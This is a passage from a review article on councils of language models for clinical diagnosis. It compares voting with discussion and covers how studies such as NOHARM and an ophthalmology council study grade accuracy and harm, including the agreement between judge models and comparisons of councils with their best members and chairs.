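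The argument's weak point is its assumption that members count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If just one member writes that the steroids can't wait because the patient may lose her sight, another might still recognize that as a good reason. In the exam council of GPT-4 copies, discussion corrected more majorities than it spoiled, which is hard to reconcile with a fair game. Choi and colleagues also measured how much members could gain if they could tell good answers from bad. When they locked every right answer as soon as a copy produced it, which requires knowing the right answer in advance, Qwen's score on the medical questions rose to 89.0%. Two practical versions, in which copies kept or adopted the majority's answer, averaged about 76% over all seven sets, still slightly below a plain vote.

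Most of these tests used very small models and multiple-choice or other short answers, so they provide little evidence about strong models writing management plans. A larger Qwen model, tested on two non-medical sets, also did about as well with voting as with debate. Giving the copies different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist, helped debate on the medical questions, where it scored 84.2% against 82.4% for a vote, a difference of five questions. Choi and colleagues also tested longer text, using news summaries, and the scores hardly changed from round to round. But those scores measured how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference. That measure could miss important differences between management plans, since a plan without steroids can share most of its words with one that includes them.

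Two medical comparisons test the value of discussion more directly. Chen, Yi and colleagues found that their panel did better than self-consistency on rare diseases, though it also wrote more text. The result is evidence that discussion can help when the right diagnosis is hard to think of, but not that it does better than self-consistency when both write the same amount of text.

Li and colleagues compared their panel of three specialists with the surgeon agent working alone, giving both the same information. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who later has a complication receives a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't. The highest value was 0.84, for a GPT-5 panel that also received summary statistics from 533 earlier patients. That was significantly better than GPT-5 alone without the statistics. But when the single agent had the same statistics,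 adding the panel made no significant difference, either in the 230 patients used for internal validation or in 120 later ones. Only 19 of those 120 had a complication, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, if the panel with statistics had been compared only with a model without them, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of discussion, when at least part of it came from the statistics.

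Voting should be the default for a single diagnosis, unless discussion improves the results enough to justify the extra work. The case for discussion is stronger in principle for management plans, but none of these comparisons tested it on them. A peer-ranking council starts with four separate answers, so a builder who saves them can compare the majority vote with the council's final diagnosis on every case, with almost no extra work.

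### Making members test the evidence

If ordinary discussion often changes members' answers at random, one remedy is to give them something to check. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from medical teaching, in which a senior doctor asks how the diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent.

Their system first chooses the specialists for a case and drafts a list of possible diagnoses. During the discussion, each specialist edits the case by removing or changing a finding, and the system measures how far the model's confidence in a diagnosis moves. In simple form, the gap is

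$$P(\text{diagnosis} \mid \text{original case}) - P(\text{diagnosis} \mid \text{edited case}).$$

Deleting the jaw pain from the case of the woman with the headache might lower the probability of giant cell arteritis from 0.80 to 0.50, while deleting her blood pressure tablet might lower it only to 0.79 (these figures are invented). A specialist who defends migraine would then have to explain the jaw pain, and one who builds an argument on the tablet would have little support. The discussion ends when the specialists agree or reach the round limit. A final judge, acting as chair, then weighs the evidence and settles any remaining dispute.

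You and colleagues tested the system with seven models on three collections of cases, two from emergency departments and one from published case reports. It had the highest average accuracy with every model, ahead of self-consistency with three samples, MDAgents, MedAgents and the panel designed by Chen, Yi and colleagues. The gain depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13.2 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, to 39.0%, while a small model trained for medical reasoning gained 2.2 points. With DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, the system scored 4.1 points higher than the next best method, which was a prompt with five worked examples rather than a council.

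With Llama, the specialists agreed on 64% to 77% of cases, depending on the collection, so the final judge often had to decide. The specialists corrected more wrong diagnoses than they spoiled right ones. Choi and colleagues' model predicts no such net gain on average unless something favours the right answer. The edited cases may do that, but the ordinary exchange of arguments could also explain the gain. The comparison is also uneven, because drawing three samples takes much less computation than having several specialists talk for several rounds and test edited cases.

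One of the emergency collections also shows how much a score can depend on format. Its reference diagnoses are often broad labels, such as unspecified fever. GPT-5-mini with the full system got 26.7% of the cases right. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a far smaller model, got the same score when given only five examples of the expected answers.

Two physicians found fewer factual errors and better logic in the system's reasoning than in ordinary step-by-step answers, but both co-authored the study. A more basic limit is that the same model evaluates the original case and the edited one. If it has never learned to connect jaw pain with giant cell arteritis, deleting the jaw pain won't change its answer, and the specialists will treat the finding as irrelevant.

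## Scoring diagnosis, management and harm

Any comparison of a council with its members depends on how researchers grade the answers, and most have graded accuracy rather than harm. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues reviewed 247 studies found in a January 2025 search. Accuracy was an outcome in 143 of them, and control of harmful information in only 23. Misaghi and colleagues scored harm, as did Wu and colleagues, but their methods differ enough that the same answer can get quite different scores.

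### An answer to grade

Suppose a council returns this answer for the 74-year-old woman with a headache, jaw pain and blurred vision:

> The most likely diagnosis is giant cell arteritis. Other possibilities are migraine, a jaw-joint disorder, shingles and trigeminal neuralgia. The next steps are to take blood today for a full blood count and markers of inflammation, start prednisolone 40 mg by mouth today without waiting for the results, refer her urgently to a rheumatologist, arrange an ultrasound of the temporal arteries, and add ciclosporin so that the steroid dose can come down sooner.

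The diagnosis is correct, and she gets steroids on the first day. But the dose is too low, since the British guideline recommends at least 60 mg by mouth for a patient with visual loss. No eye doctor sees her that day. The guideline also advises against ciclosporin.

### Judging the answer as a whole

In the ophthalmology study, a language model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference written by clinicians. This judge model received the vignette, the reference diagnosis, the case author's free-text reasoning and the answer, and returned as many as seven judgments, each with a one-sentence explanation. The last column shows marks that a careful grader might give the sample answer.

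| Judgment | Possible marks | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Correct, incorrect | Correct |
| Position of the right diagnosis | First to fifth, absent | First |
| Differential diagnosis | Complete, partial, incomplete | Partial |
| Management plan | Complete, partial, incomplete | Partial |
| Potential harm | Present, absent | Present |
| Type of harm | Commission, omission, both | Both |
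| Severity of harm | Mild, moderate, severe | Moderate or severe |

The judge also accepts synonyms as correct, such as "temporal arteritis", but has to reject a diagnosis that is too broad, such as "vasculitis" alone. When the main diagnosis is wrong, the judge checks whether the right one is among the four alternatives.

The differential is partial because it leaves out a transient ischaemic attack, which can precede a stroke. Misaghi and colleagues told the judge not to penalise a missing alternative that was unlikely or not urgent, unless missing it could seriously harm the patient. The plan is partial because it has the right overall direction but changes one critical step and omits another. If it had left out steroids altogether, it would be incomplete.

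An answer counts as harmful if it makes an unsafe recommendation, omits a clearly necessary step, or gives a wrong diagnosis that would lead to harmful treatment. Small inaccuracies that would not change the outcome don't count. One example of omission in the judge's instructions is failing to recommend urgent steroids for suspected giant cell arteritis.

Severity is harder to judge. Severe harm means possible permanent loss of vision, loss of an eye or a threat to life, while moderate harm is significant but recoverable. One grader might rate the harm from the sample answer as severe because the woman could go blind on too low a dose, and another might rate it as moderate because she starts steroids that day.

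The judge records only the worst potential consequence, so a council's harm rate can stay the same even when its plans improve. For example, if the chair deleted ciclosporin, the type of harm would change from "both" to "omission", but the answer would still count as harmful.

### Rating every possible action

For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had physicians decide in advance which actions would help or harm each patient. The researchers first asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate actions and got 17,278 suggestions. Merging near-duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. The list may lack an important action that none of the models suggested, and omitting that action would not lower an answer's score.

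Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The scale comes from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which experts judge whether a treatment's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The doctor should take actions rated 7 to 9. Omitting an action rated 9 could cause severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. Recommending an action rated 1 could cause severe harm, a 2 moderate harm and a 3 mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain.

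The severity levels follow World Health Organization definitions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), severe harm requires life-saving treatment or another major intervention, and involves a shorter life expectancy or major lasting harm, such as permanent blindness.

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. Otherwise it drops to moderate, and the same rule separates moderate from mild. The table applies these rules to the sample answer, with invented ratings and a much shorter list than a real case would have.

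| Action | Ratings | Harm if the answer gets it wrong | Weight | In the sample answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose steroids today | 9, 9, 9 | Severe | 24 | Partly |
| Eye doctor the same day | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate | 8 | No |
| Blood tests | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
| Urgent rheumatology referral | 8, 8, 9 | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
| Ultrasound or biopsy | 7, 8, 8 | Mild | 1 | Yes |
| Advice on when to come back | 7, 7, 8 | Mild | 1 | No |
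| Aspirin | 5, 5, 6 | Uncertain | 1/3 | No |
| Ciclosporin | 2, 2, 1 | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
| Waiting for blood results before steroids | 1, 1, 1 | Severe | 24 | No |

Two of the three physicians think omitting the same-day eye examination could cause severe harm. The third physician's rating of 8 makes the omission moderate and cuts its weight from 24 to 8. The unanimity rule stops one cautious physician from inflating the number of severe errors, but it also makes NOHARM's severe-harm rates lower than they would be under a majority rule.

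The physicians' ratings were within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is a loose standard for agreement on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though 7 means mild harm and 9 means severe harm.

#### Turning the ratings into a score

Severity-weighted recall is the share of the needed care that the answer includes, with more weight on steps that are more dangerous to omit:

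$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions included}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions}}.$$

Severity-weighted precision falls when the answer includes inappropriate or uncertain actions. A simple formula that fits the description by Wu and colleagues is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions included}}{\text{weight of all listed actions included}}.$$

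A partly correct action, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, gets half credit. The low steroid dose therefore earns 12 of its 24 points. Blood tests and the rheumatology referral earn 8 each, and the ultrasound earns 1, for a total of 29. All the appropriate actions together are worth 50. Ciclosporin adds 8 to the bottom of the precision formula, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{29}{50} = 0.58, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{29}{29+8} \approx 0.78.$$

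NOHARM's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.67.$$

The score also shows which correction matters most. Raising the steroid dose to the recommended level would increase F1 to 0.83, adding the same-day eye examination would increase it to 0.78, and deleting ciclosporin would increase it to 0.73. If the answer recommended no steroids, F1 would fall to 0.45. A builder can learn more from these differences than from a single mark of "harmful".

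But half credit can be too much. The low dose earns more points than the blood tests and ultrasound combined, though it might not save the woman's sight.

The weights are also partly a matter of convention. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to those weights hardly altered the ranking of the models. That stability doesn't establish that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones.

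Anyone comparing NOHARM results also needs to check which version they come from, because the December 2025 version used three other measures. Safety added up the weighted errors in a case but capped the total at one severe error, so further errors did not lower the score. A Safety score of 70% is therefore not equivalent to an F1 of 0.70. Completeness was the share of cases in which the answer included every action rated above 7. The sample answer would fail that test for omitting the eye examination alone. Restraint was the share of appropriate actions among those that were appropriate or uncertain.

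### How far judge models agree

Misaghi and colleagues had 1,500 answers to grade, 100 from each of 12 single models and three councils. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge and repeated the grading with OpenAI's o4-mini. They say grading so many answers by hand would have taken too many resources.

They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

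$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge handed out its marks at random in the same proportions. Opus called 27.9% of the answers harmful and o4-mini called 36.2% harmful. Two judges with those rates would agree on 56.1% of answers by chance. The real judges agreed on 82.4%, so kappa is

$$\frac{0.824 - 0.561}{1 - 0.561} \approx 0.599.$$

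| Judgment | Same mark from both judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 96.7% | 0.856 |
| Position of the right diagnosis | 95.8% | 0.823 |
| Harm present | 82.4% | 0.599 |
| Type of harm | 73.1% | 0.569 |
| Severity of harm | 64.2% | 0.369 |
| Differential diagnosis | 62.3% | 0.365 |
| Management plan | 62.3% | 0.351 |

The judges agreed well on whether the diagnosis was right, but much less on whether the plan was complete. This is a particular problem for councils because their main expected benefit is adding missing steps and removing dangerous ones.

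In the study's totals, Opus marked 419 answers as harmful and o4-mini marked 543, but the two lists shared only 349 answers. Of the 264 answers they disagreed about, o4-mini marked 194 as harmful and Opus marked 70. The agreement on severity seems to cover only the 349 answers that both judges marked as harmful. Even on those, they chose different levels of severity more than a third of the time.

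NOHARM's judge models did better in a test against physicians. They agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. This supports using models for that task, but it does not show that they judge harm as well in the ophthalmology study. In NOHARM, physicians had already rated every action, so the judge only had to decide how fully the answer included each one. Opus and o4-mini had to identify the critical steps in a clinician's notes, check the answer for them, and decide what could happen if any were missing. NOHARM's kappa also gives partial credit for near agreement, unlike the one in the ophthalmology study.

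Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Misaghi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had only limited oversight of the grading, so the reported kappas measure agreement between the models, not accuracy. A builder could test the judges' accuracy by having clinicians grade a sample of the answers without knowing which came from the council.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical models. Panels generally had five or fewer graders, and researchers often wrote their own rubrics. Subjective grading was among the main limitations. Clinician grading is therefore most useful when several clinicians grade the same answers and the researchers report how often the clinicians agree.

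### What happens when the judge changes

The choice of judge changed the harm rates considerably. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers judged potentially harmful, first by Opus and then by o4-mini.

| Type of model | Council | Average member |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial | 10 → 19 | 22.5 → 33.2 |
| Fast commercial | 16 → 21 | 31.8 → 38.5 |
| Open-source | 22 → 36 | 38.5 → 45.0 |

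The flagship council's harm rate nearly doubled when a different judge scored the same answers. A claim that "only 10% of the council's answers were harmful" is therefore incomplete without the judge's name, and the figure can't be reliably compared with a rate from a study that used another judge.

Comparisons within the study are more reliable. With either judge, all three councils had significantly lower harm rates than their average members. The open-source council's advantage shrank from 16.5 percentage points with one judge to 9 with the other, so Misaghi and colleagues' claim that the size of the differences also held is too strong for that council.

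Changing the judge also affects whether that council beats its best member, which matters to a hospital choosing between the council and a single model. With Opus as the judge, 22% of the council's answers were rated harmful, against 28% for the safest member, Kimi K2. With o4-mini as the judge, the council's rate was 36%, and another member, GLM 4.7, did better at 32%. The difference between the council and GLM 4.7 is not significant, with a 95% interval from about 6 points in the council's favour to 14 against it.

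### Where the scores can mislead

#### A wrong diagnosis can count twice

Misaghi and colleagues treated a wrong diagnosis as harmful, and no clinician reviewed those decisions afterwards. A council that gets more diagnoses right will therefore tend to have a lower harm rate even if its plans are no better. For example, a judge could mark an answer as harmful because it put migraine first, even if it also recommended the high-dose steroids and same-day eye examination that would protect the woman's sight.

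The published totals allow a rough check. If Opus marked every answer with a wrong diagnosis as harmful, fewer wrong diagnoses would account for 4.25 of the 12.5 points by which the flagship council beat its average member on harm, and 9.5 of the 15.75 points for the fast commercial council.

On the same assumption, 5 of the flagship council's 95 correctly diagnosed cases had a harmful plan, compared with 53 of 363 for its members. So better diagnosis probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Future studies could settle this by reporting harm separately for correctly diagnosed cases.

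#### Five steps may be too few

The ophthalmology study allows only five next steps, but the British guideline's full plan for giant cell arteritis has more, so even a model that could list the whole plan would have to leave some steps out.

Misaghi and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the judge to overlook missing steps that were not critical. Members and councils had the same limit on list length, so neither could gain by writing more. But the share of omissions could be quite different in a hospital that let the council write a full plan.

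NOHARM, which is hosted on ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, accepts a free-text plan with no required structure. In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model to avoid harm at all costs and to give no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary. Compared with a prompt that encouraged more action, this prompt improved Safety for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it for GPT-5. The limit can thus help a model that recommends too much and hurt one that recommends too little, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

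#### A judge may miss what the answer implies

If an answer says "admit her to the eye unit now", a doctor would assume that an ophthalmologist will examine her that day. A literal judge might still mark the eye examination as missing, while a generous judge can count "refer urgently" as a same-day examination when the writer meant next week.

Misaghi and colleagues told their judges to compare meaning instead of exact wording. The scoring rules in NOHARM go further, giving credit for two appropriate actions when one covers the other. If the physicians consider two options equally good, such as ultrasound and biopsy, either is enough. An answer that is vague about details gets half credit. These rules reduce the problem, but the judge still has to decide what the writer meant.

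#### Style and length can affect the marks

A judge model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. The judges in the ophthalmology study were not members of any council, but they were made by Anthropic and OpenAI, which also made some of the members. The results show no obvious bias towards a judge's own company. Anthropic's Opus found harm in 33% of answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, the figures were 43% and 16%, about 10 percentage points higher for both models.

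A council's answer might also stand out because the chair polished it. The shared answer format guards against this, and Misaghi and colleagues told the chair not to praise its own work. The judge's prompt had a slot for the model's name, but the researchers state that the judges saw masked answers.

Longer answers have an advantage in NOHARM because they can include more of the listed actions. When Wu and colleagues penalized answers longer than the longest expert reference, the models' ranking barely changed (rank correlation above 0.99). They also tested prompts that asked for answers of about 200 and 500 words. A builder should still keep answer lengths similar when comparing a council with one model, since a chair with four plans to draw on may write more.

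### Using a jury of models

If one judge can shift the results this much, using several is an obvious remedy. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a jury of five models. A small model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 medical questions from three benchmarks, and the jury graded the 2,849 non-empty answers.

Each of the five jurors scored answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. Informational harm covers wrong or incomplete medical facts. The other six are social, psychological and economic harm, loss of patient autonomy, loss of privacy, and damage to trust in sound evidence. The jury's score for each kind was the median, and an answer was "Critical" if any of its seven medians was 0.4 or more. Of the answers to MedQA questions, 13.4% were "Critical".

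The jurors scored harm very differently. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for informational harm were 40% of the mean. Ministral-14B was the most lenient juror overall. It may have favoured its own answers, but the study design can't separate this from a general tendency to give low scores.

The median limits the influence of any one juror, but the claim that it protects against two unreliable jurors is overstated. Suppose three reliable jurors give scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for a median of 0.3. If two unreliable jurors both give 0.9, the median of all five is 0.5 and the answer becomes Critical. Like a voting council, a jury can fail when its members make the same mistake.

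In one of the study's examples, a 14-year-old girl has returned from Indonesia with fever, constipation followed by diarrhoea, an enlarged liver and spleen, and a faint rash. The question asked for the most likely organism, and Ministral-14B answered *Salmonella* Typhi, the cause of typhoid fever. Four jurors gave this answer 0.5 or more for informational harm, and the median was 0.6. Some objected that it did not discuss other diagnoses, although the question had not asked for them. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the case is a textbook description of typhoid and that the verdict may be a false alarm.

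The jurors saw only the question, the answer and a description of the harm to look for. Without a reference answer, they had to rely on their own medical knowledge. The instructions described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as acceptable, but the final rule counted 0.4 as Critical.

No physician has checked the verdicts, so the 13.4% is not an estimate of how many answers were unsafe. For now, the jury is better suited to choosing answers for a clinician to review than to deciding whether a council is safer than one model. A builder who wants several judges could instead give each one NOHARM's physician-rated list. The judges could then still disagree about what an answer recommends, but not about which actions are dangerous.

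## What the ophthalmology councils achieved, and compared with what

Misaghi and colleagues ran their experiment in February and March 2026, with 12 models in three councils of four. One council had flagship models from four American companies, another had faster and cheaper models from the same companies, and the third had Chinese open-source models. Each model's own answers to the 100 eye vignettes were also used in its council's deliberation, so any difference between a member and its council arose after the members had answered.

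The table gives the marks from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6. There were 100 vignettes, so each percentage for a single model or council is also a number of cases.

| System | Right diagnosis (%) | Potentially harmful (%) | Complete differential (%) | Complete management plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship council** | 95 | 10 | 55 | 80 |
| Pooled members | 90.75 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 64.75 |
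| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 14 | 53 | 72 |
| Grok 4 | 90 | 36 | 24 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 33 | 41 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 94 | 7 | 72 | 90 |
| **Fast council** | 96 | 16 | 53 | 75 |
| Pooled members | 86.5 | 31.75 | 38.5 | 54.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 25 | 36 | 60 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 86 | 38 | 32 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 55 | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 9 | 66 | 85 |
| **Open-source council** | 91 | 22 | 46 | 65 |
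| Pooled members | 83.25 | 38.5 | 26.75 | 45.25 |
| GLM 4.7 | 89 | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92 | 28 | 39 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77 | 45 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 75 | 50 | 22 | 32 |

### Against the average member

All three councils beat their average member (their members' pooled results) on both of the study's main measures. The differences below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

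| Council | Change in accuracy | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | +4.25 (0.45 to 8.05) | −12.5 (−16.86 to −8.14) |
| Fast | +9.5 (5.31 to 13.59) | −15.75 (−21.49 to −10.01) |
| Open-source | +7.75 (4.17 to 11.33) | −16.5 (−22.27 to −10.73) |

With o4-mini as the judge, the gains in accuracy were slightly larger, at 6, 10.75 and 9.5 points.

These results are solid, but few hospitals need to know how a council compares with its average member. The average member's score is what a hospital would get if it picked one of the four models at random for each case. It also depends heavily on the weakest member. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, the fast models' average would be 24% harmful answers instead of 31.75%. So a builder could make a council look better by adding a poor model, as long as the chair ignored its answers.

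Misaghi and colleagues grouped the models by type so that they could attribute any gains to differences in reasoning rather than quality. But quality still varied widely within each group, with harm rates from 7% to 36% among the flagship members and from 9% to 55% among the fast ones. With gaps that large, a council can beat its average member just by following its strongest.

The councils diagnosed better than their members mostly because they moved the right diagnosis to the top of the list. Across all three councils, 94% of answers had the right diagnosis first, compared with about 87% for the members. According to the published figures, the right diagnosis was somewhere among the five listed in a little over 96% of the councils' answers and nearly 95% of the members'. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for rare diseases: mixing models from different companies did more to get the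 right diagnosis onto the list than to put it first. The difference is probably due to the difficulty of the cases. The eye vignettes describe conditions that a general ophthalmologist should recognize, so most members already had the right diagnosis somewhere on the list.

The councils' management plans were also more complete than their members', with 2.1 to 2.4 times the odds of a better mark, such as complete instead of partial. For the differential diagnosis, the odds were 1.4 times as high for the flagship council, 1.9 for the fast one and 2.3 for the open-source one. The two judges often disagreed about completeness, so the exact sizes of these differences are less reliable than their direction.

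### Against the best member

The councils' advantage in diagnosis nearly disappears when each is compared with its best member. The flagship council tied with Gemini 3 Pro, the fast council got one more case right than GPT-5.2, and the open-source council got one fewer right than Kimi K2.

Two councils each gave more harmful answers than one of their member models. The flagship council gave 10, compared with 7 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and the fast council gave 16, compared with 9 from GPT-5.2. On harm, a rescue is a case where the council's answer is safe and the member's is harmful, and a loss is the reverse. The flagship council had one rescue and four losses against GPT-5.2 Pro, and the fast council had one rescue and eight losses against GPT-5.2.

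If rescues and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about 38% of the time. For eight to one, the figure is about 4%. An approximate 95% interval for the difference comes from the same counts. With $l$ losses, $r$ rescues and $n$ cases, it is

$$\frac{l-r}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{l+r-\frac{(l-r)^2}{n}}.$$

For the fast council, this gives a 7-percentage-point increase in harm (interval 1.28 to 12.72), as Misaghi and colleagues report. For the flagship council, it gives a 3-point increase (interval −1.3 to 7.3). So the fast council was less safe than GPT-5.2 on these vignettes, but the flagship council may have been as safe as GPT-5.2 Pro or slightly safer.

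The study compares 12 members with their councils, so one result like the eight-to-one split could occur by chance. But o4-mini also found harm more often in the fast council's answers than in GPT-5.2's (21% against 13%, with an interval for the difference of 0.32 to 15.68 percentage points). Both judges graded the same answers, so their agreement rules out a quirk of one judge but not an unlucky set of cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro also wrote complete management plans in significantly more cases than their councils did, 85 against 75 for GPT-5.2 and 90 against 80 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

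GPT-5.2 alone also matched the flagship council on diagnosis, with 95 correct each, and gave 9 harmful answers to the council's 10. The council needed nine calls per case to models from four companies.

Choosing the best member after seeing the scores favours that member, because some of its lead may be luck. This matters little for the two OpenAI models, since each had the lowest harm rate in its group with both judges. It matters more for the open-source council, whose safest member changed with the judge. With Opus, the judge more favourable to the council, the council had eight rescues and two losses against Kimi K2, and its harm rate was 6 points lower. Even then, the interval runs from 12.1 points lower to 0.1 higher, so some doubt remains.

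For the second judge's results, the intervals are more reliable than the P values. The P values published for the individual open-source models repeat those of the fast models, row by row, and can't be right. For example, the open-source council was 20 points more accurate than Qwen3 235B, with an interval from 10.81 to 29.19, but the published P value is .15. An interval that far from zero implies a P value well below .001.

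### Against the chair

A hospital might also ask whether the other three members improved on what the chair would have written alone. Answering this requires knowing which models chaired, but Misaghi and colleagues don't name them in their text. They picked each chair by its LMArena rank on 9 February 2026.

Rankings from around that date make it fairly clear which models chaired two of the councils. In *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), the banking group MUFG's summary of the LMArena lists, Gemini 3 Pro was first in January and fourth in February, ahead of the other members of the flagship council both times. GLM 4.7 was 39th in April and was the only member of the open-source council in the top 40.

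The fast council's chair was probably Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked third in January. The researchers list it first among the council's members, as they do the likely chairs of the other two councils. But in February a chat version of GPT-5.2 ranked one place above it, and if the researchers treated that version as the GPT-5.2 in their council, GPT-5.2 was the chair.

The table compares each likely chair with its council, using Opus's marks.

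| Likely chair | Right diagnoses, chair → council | Rescues, losses | Harmful answers, chair → council | Rescues, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 → 95 | 4, 4 | 14 → 10 | 5, 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 → 96 | 5, 1 | 25 → 16 | 13, 4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 89 → 91 | 3, 1 | 31 → 22 | 10, 1 |

None of the gains in diagnosis was statistically clear. The fall in harm was clear for Gemini 3 Flash (interval −16.9 to −1.1) and GLM 4.7 (−15.3 to −2.7), but not quite for Gemini 3 Pro (−8.7 to 0.7). With o4-mini, the fall was clear for both Gemini models, but the open-source council did slightly worse than GLM 4.7. So there is reasonable evidence that a Gemini chair wrote safer answers after reading the others' work. But deliberation made GPT-5.2's answers less safe when it chaired the fast council.

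Part of the improvement may not require a council. The chair works on each case three times, and a model that reviews and revises only its own work may also catch some of its mistakes. Misaghi and colleagues did not test this, so the chair comparison can't separate the effect of seeing other models' answers from the effect of reviewing the case again.

#### Whose diagnosis the council followed

Judging by the published counts, the flagship council also seems to have followed GPT-5.2 Pro more than its chair, Gemini 3 Pro, on diagnosis. The council and GPT-5.2 Pro were both right on 94 of the 100 cases and both wrong on five, so their results matched on 99. The council's results matched Gemini 3 Pro's on 92. For the fast council, the figures were 99 with GPT-5.2 and 94 with Gemini 3 Flash.

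This usually helped, but it also led the flagship council to reject some correct diagnoses. Of the five cases the council got wrong, Gemini 3 Pro had four right, Grok 4 had three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one and GPT-5.2 Pro had none. Gemini and Grok must therefore both have been right on at least two cases, which means the council returned a wrong diagnosis at least twice when half its members had the right one. If Gemini 3 Pro was the chair, it gave up its own correct diagnosis four times.

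The chair was instructed to favour higher-ranked views, which could produce this pattern if the members usually ranked GPT-5.2 Pro's answers highly. But the study doesn't report the rankings, and two systems can be wrong on the same case with different diagnoses. Someone building a council could save the rankings and check whether the chair abandons good answers because the members ranked another answer higher.

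#### The missing vote

Misaghi and colleagues did not test a simple vote, and their published totals are not detailed enough to work out how one would have scored. From those totals, we can infer only that at least three of the four flagship members were right on between 83 and 96 cases. The council was right on 95, near the top of that range, so deliberation may have improved on a vote by many cases or not at all.

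Voting on whole plans is impractical, so a simple baseline for harm would be the plan that the members ranked highest, without a rewrite by the chair. If GPT-5.2 Pro's plans usually ranked highest, this baseline could have been safer than the chair's synthesis.

### What the coverage figures add

The study also summarizes rescues and losses as a net coverage gain (ΔCoverage). This is the share of a member's correct diagnoses that the council also makes, minus the share of the council's correct diagnoses that the member also makes.

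For the flagship council, comparing each of four members on 100 cases gives 400 pairs of answers. Both answers were right in 355 pairs, only the council's in 25, and only the member's in 8. The members were therefore right 363 times. The council's 95 right answers each count four times, which makes 380. The net coverage gain is

$$\frac{355}{363} - \frac{355}{380} \approx 0.978 - 0.934 = 0.044,$$

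or 4.4 percentage points. For the fast and open-source councils, it was 9.8 and 8.4 points.

These numbers look like extra evidence, but they are almost the same as the gains in accuracy. If both systems are right on $a$ cases, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{a(r-l)}{(a+r)(a+l)}.$$

The result is positive whenever rescues outnumber losses, which is exactly when the council is more accurate. The flagship council's accuracy gain is $(25-8)/400$, or 4.25 points, so the coverage figure adds very little.

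The two measures differ more when one system scores badly. On safety, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 45 safe answers, and the fast council answered those 45 cases and 39 others safely. Harm therefore fell by 39 points, but the net coverage gain is $45/45 - 45/84$, or 46.4 points. Quoting the coverage figure as a reduction in harm would overstate the benefit. The same applies to the range of 13.6 to 20.6 points in the study's abstract, since harm fell by 12.5 to 16.5 points compared with the pooled members.

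Each council found at most one correct diagnosis that all its members had missed. GPT-5.2 Pro had already got 94 of the flagship council's 95 correct diagnoses, GPT-5.2 had got 95 of the fast council's 96, and Kimi K2 had got 90 of the open-source council's 91. Misaghi and colleagues write that deliberation expanded the solution space beyond the reach of any individual member, but for diagnosis the expansion was tiny.

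### The shift toward omission

Omission was the only type of harm in 60.4% of the councils' harmful answers and 44.5% of the members', a difference of about 16 points (interval 3.21 to 28.67). Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation filters out dangerous recommendations but may sometimes overcorrect and drop something relevant.

The percentages are easy to misread because they describe only harmful answers, which were less common among the councils' answers than among the members'. Opus classified 48 of the councils' 300 answers as harmful, and 371 of the members' 1,200. The last two columns of the table convert the published shares into rates per 100 answers, which do not appear in the study.

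| Type of harm | Share of councils' harmful answers | Share of members' harmful answers | Councils, per 100 answers | Members, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
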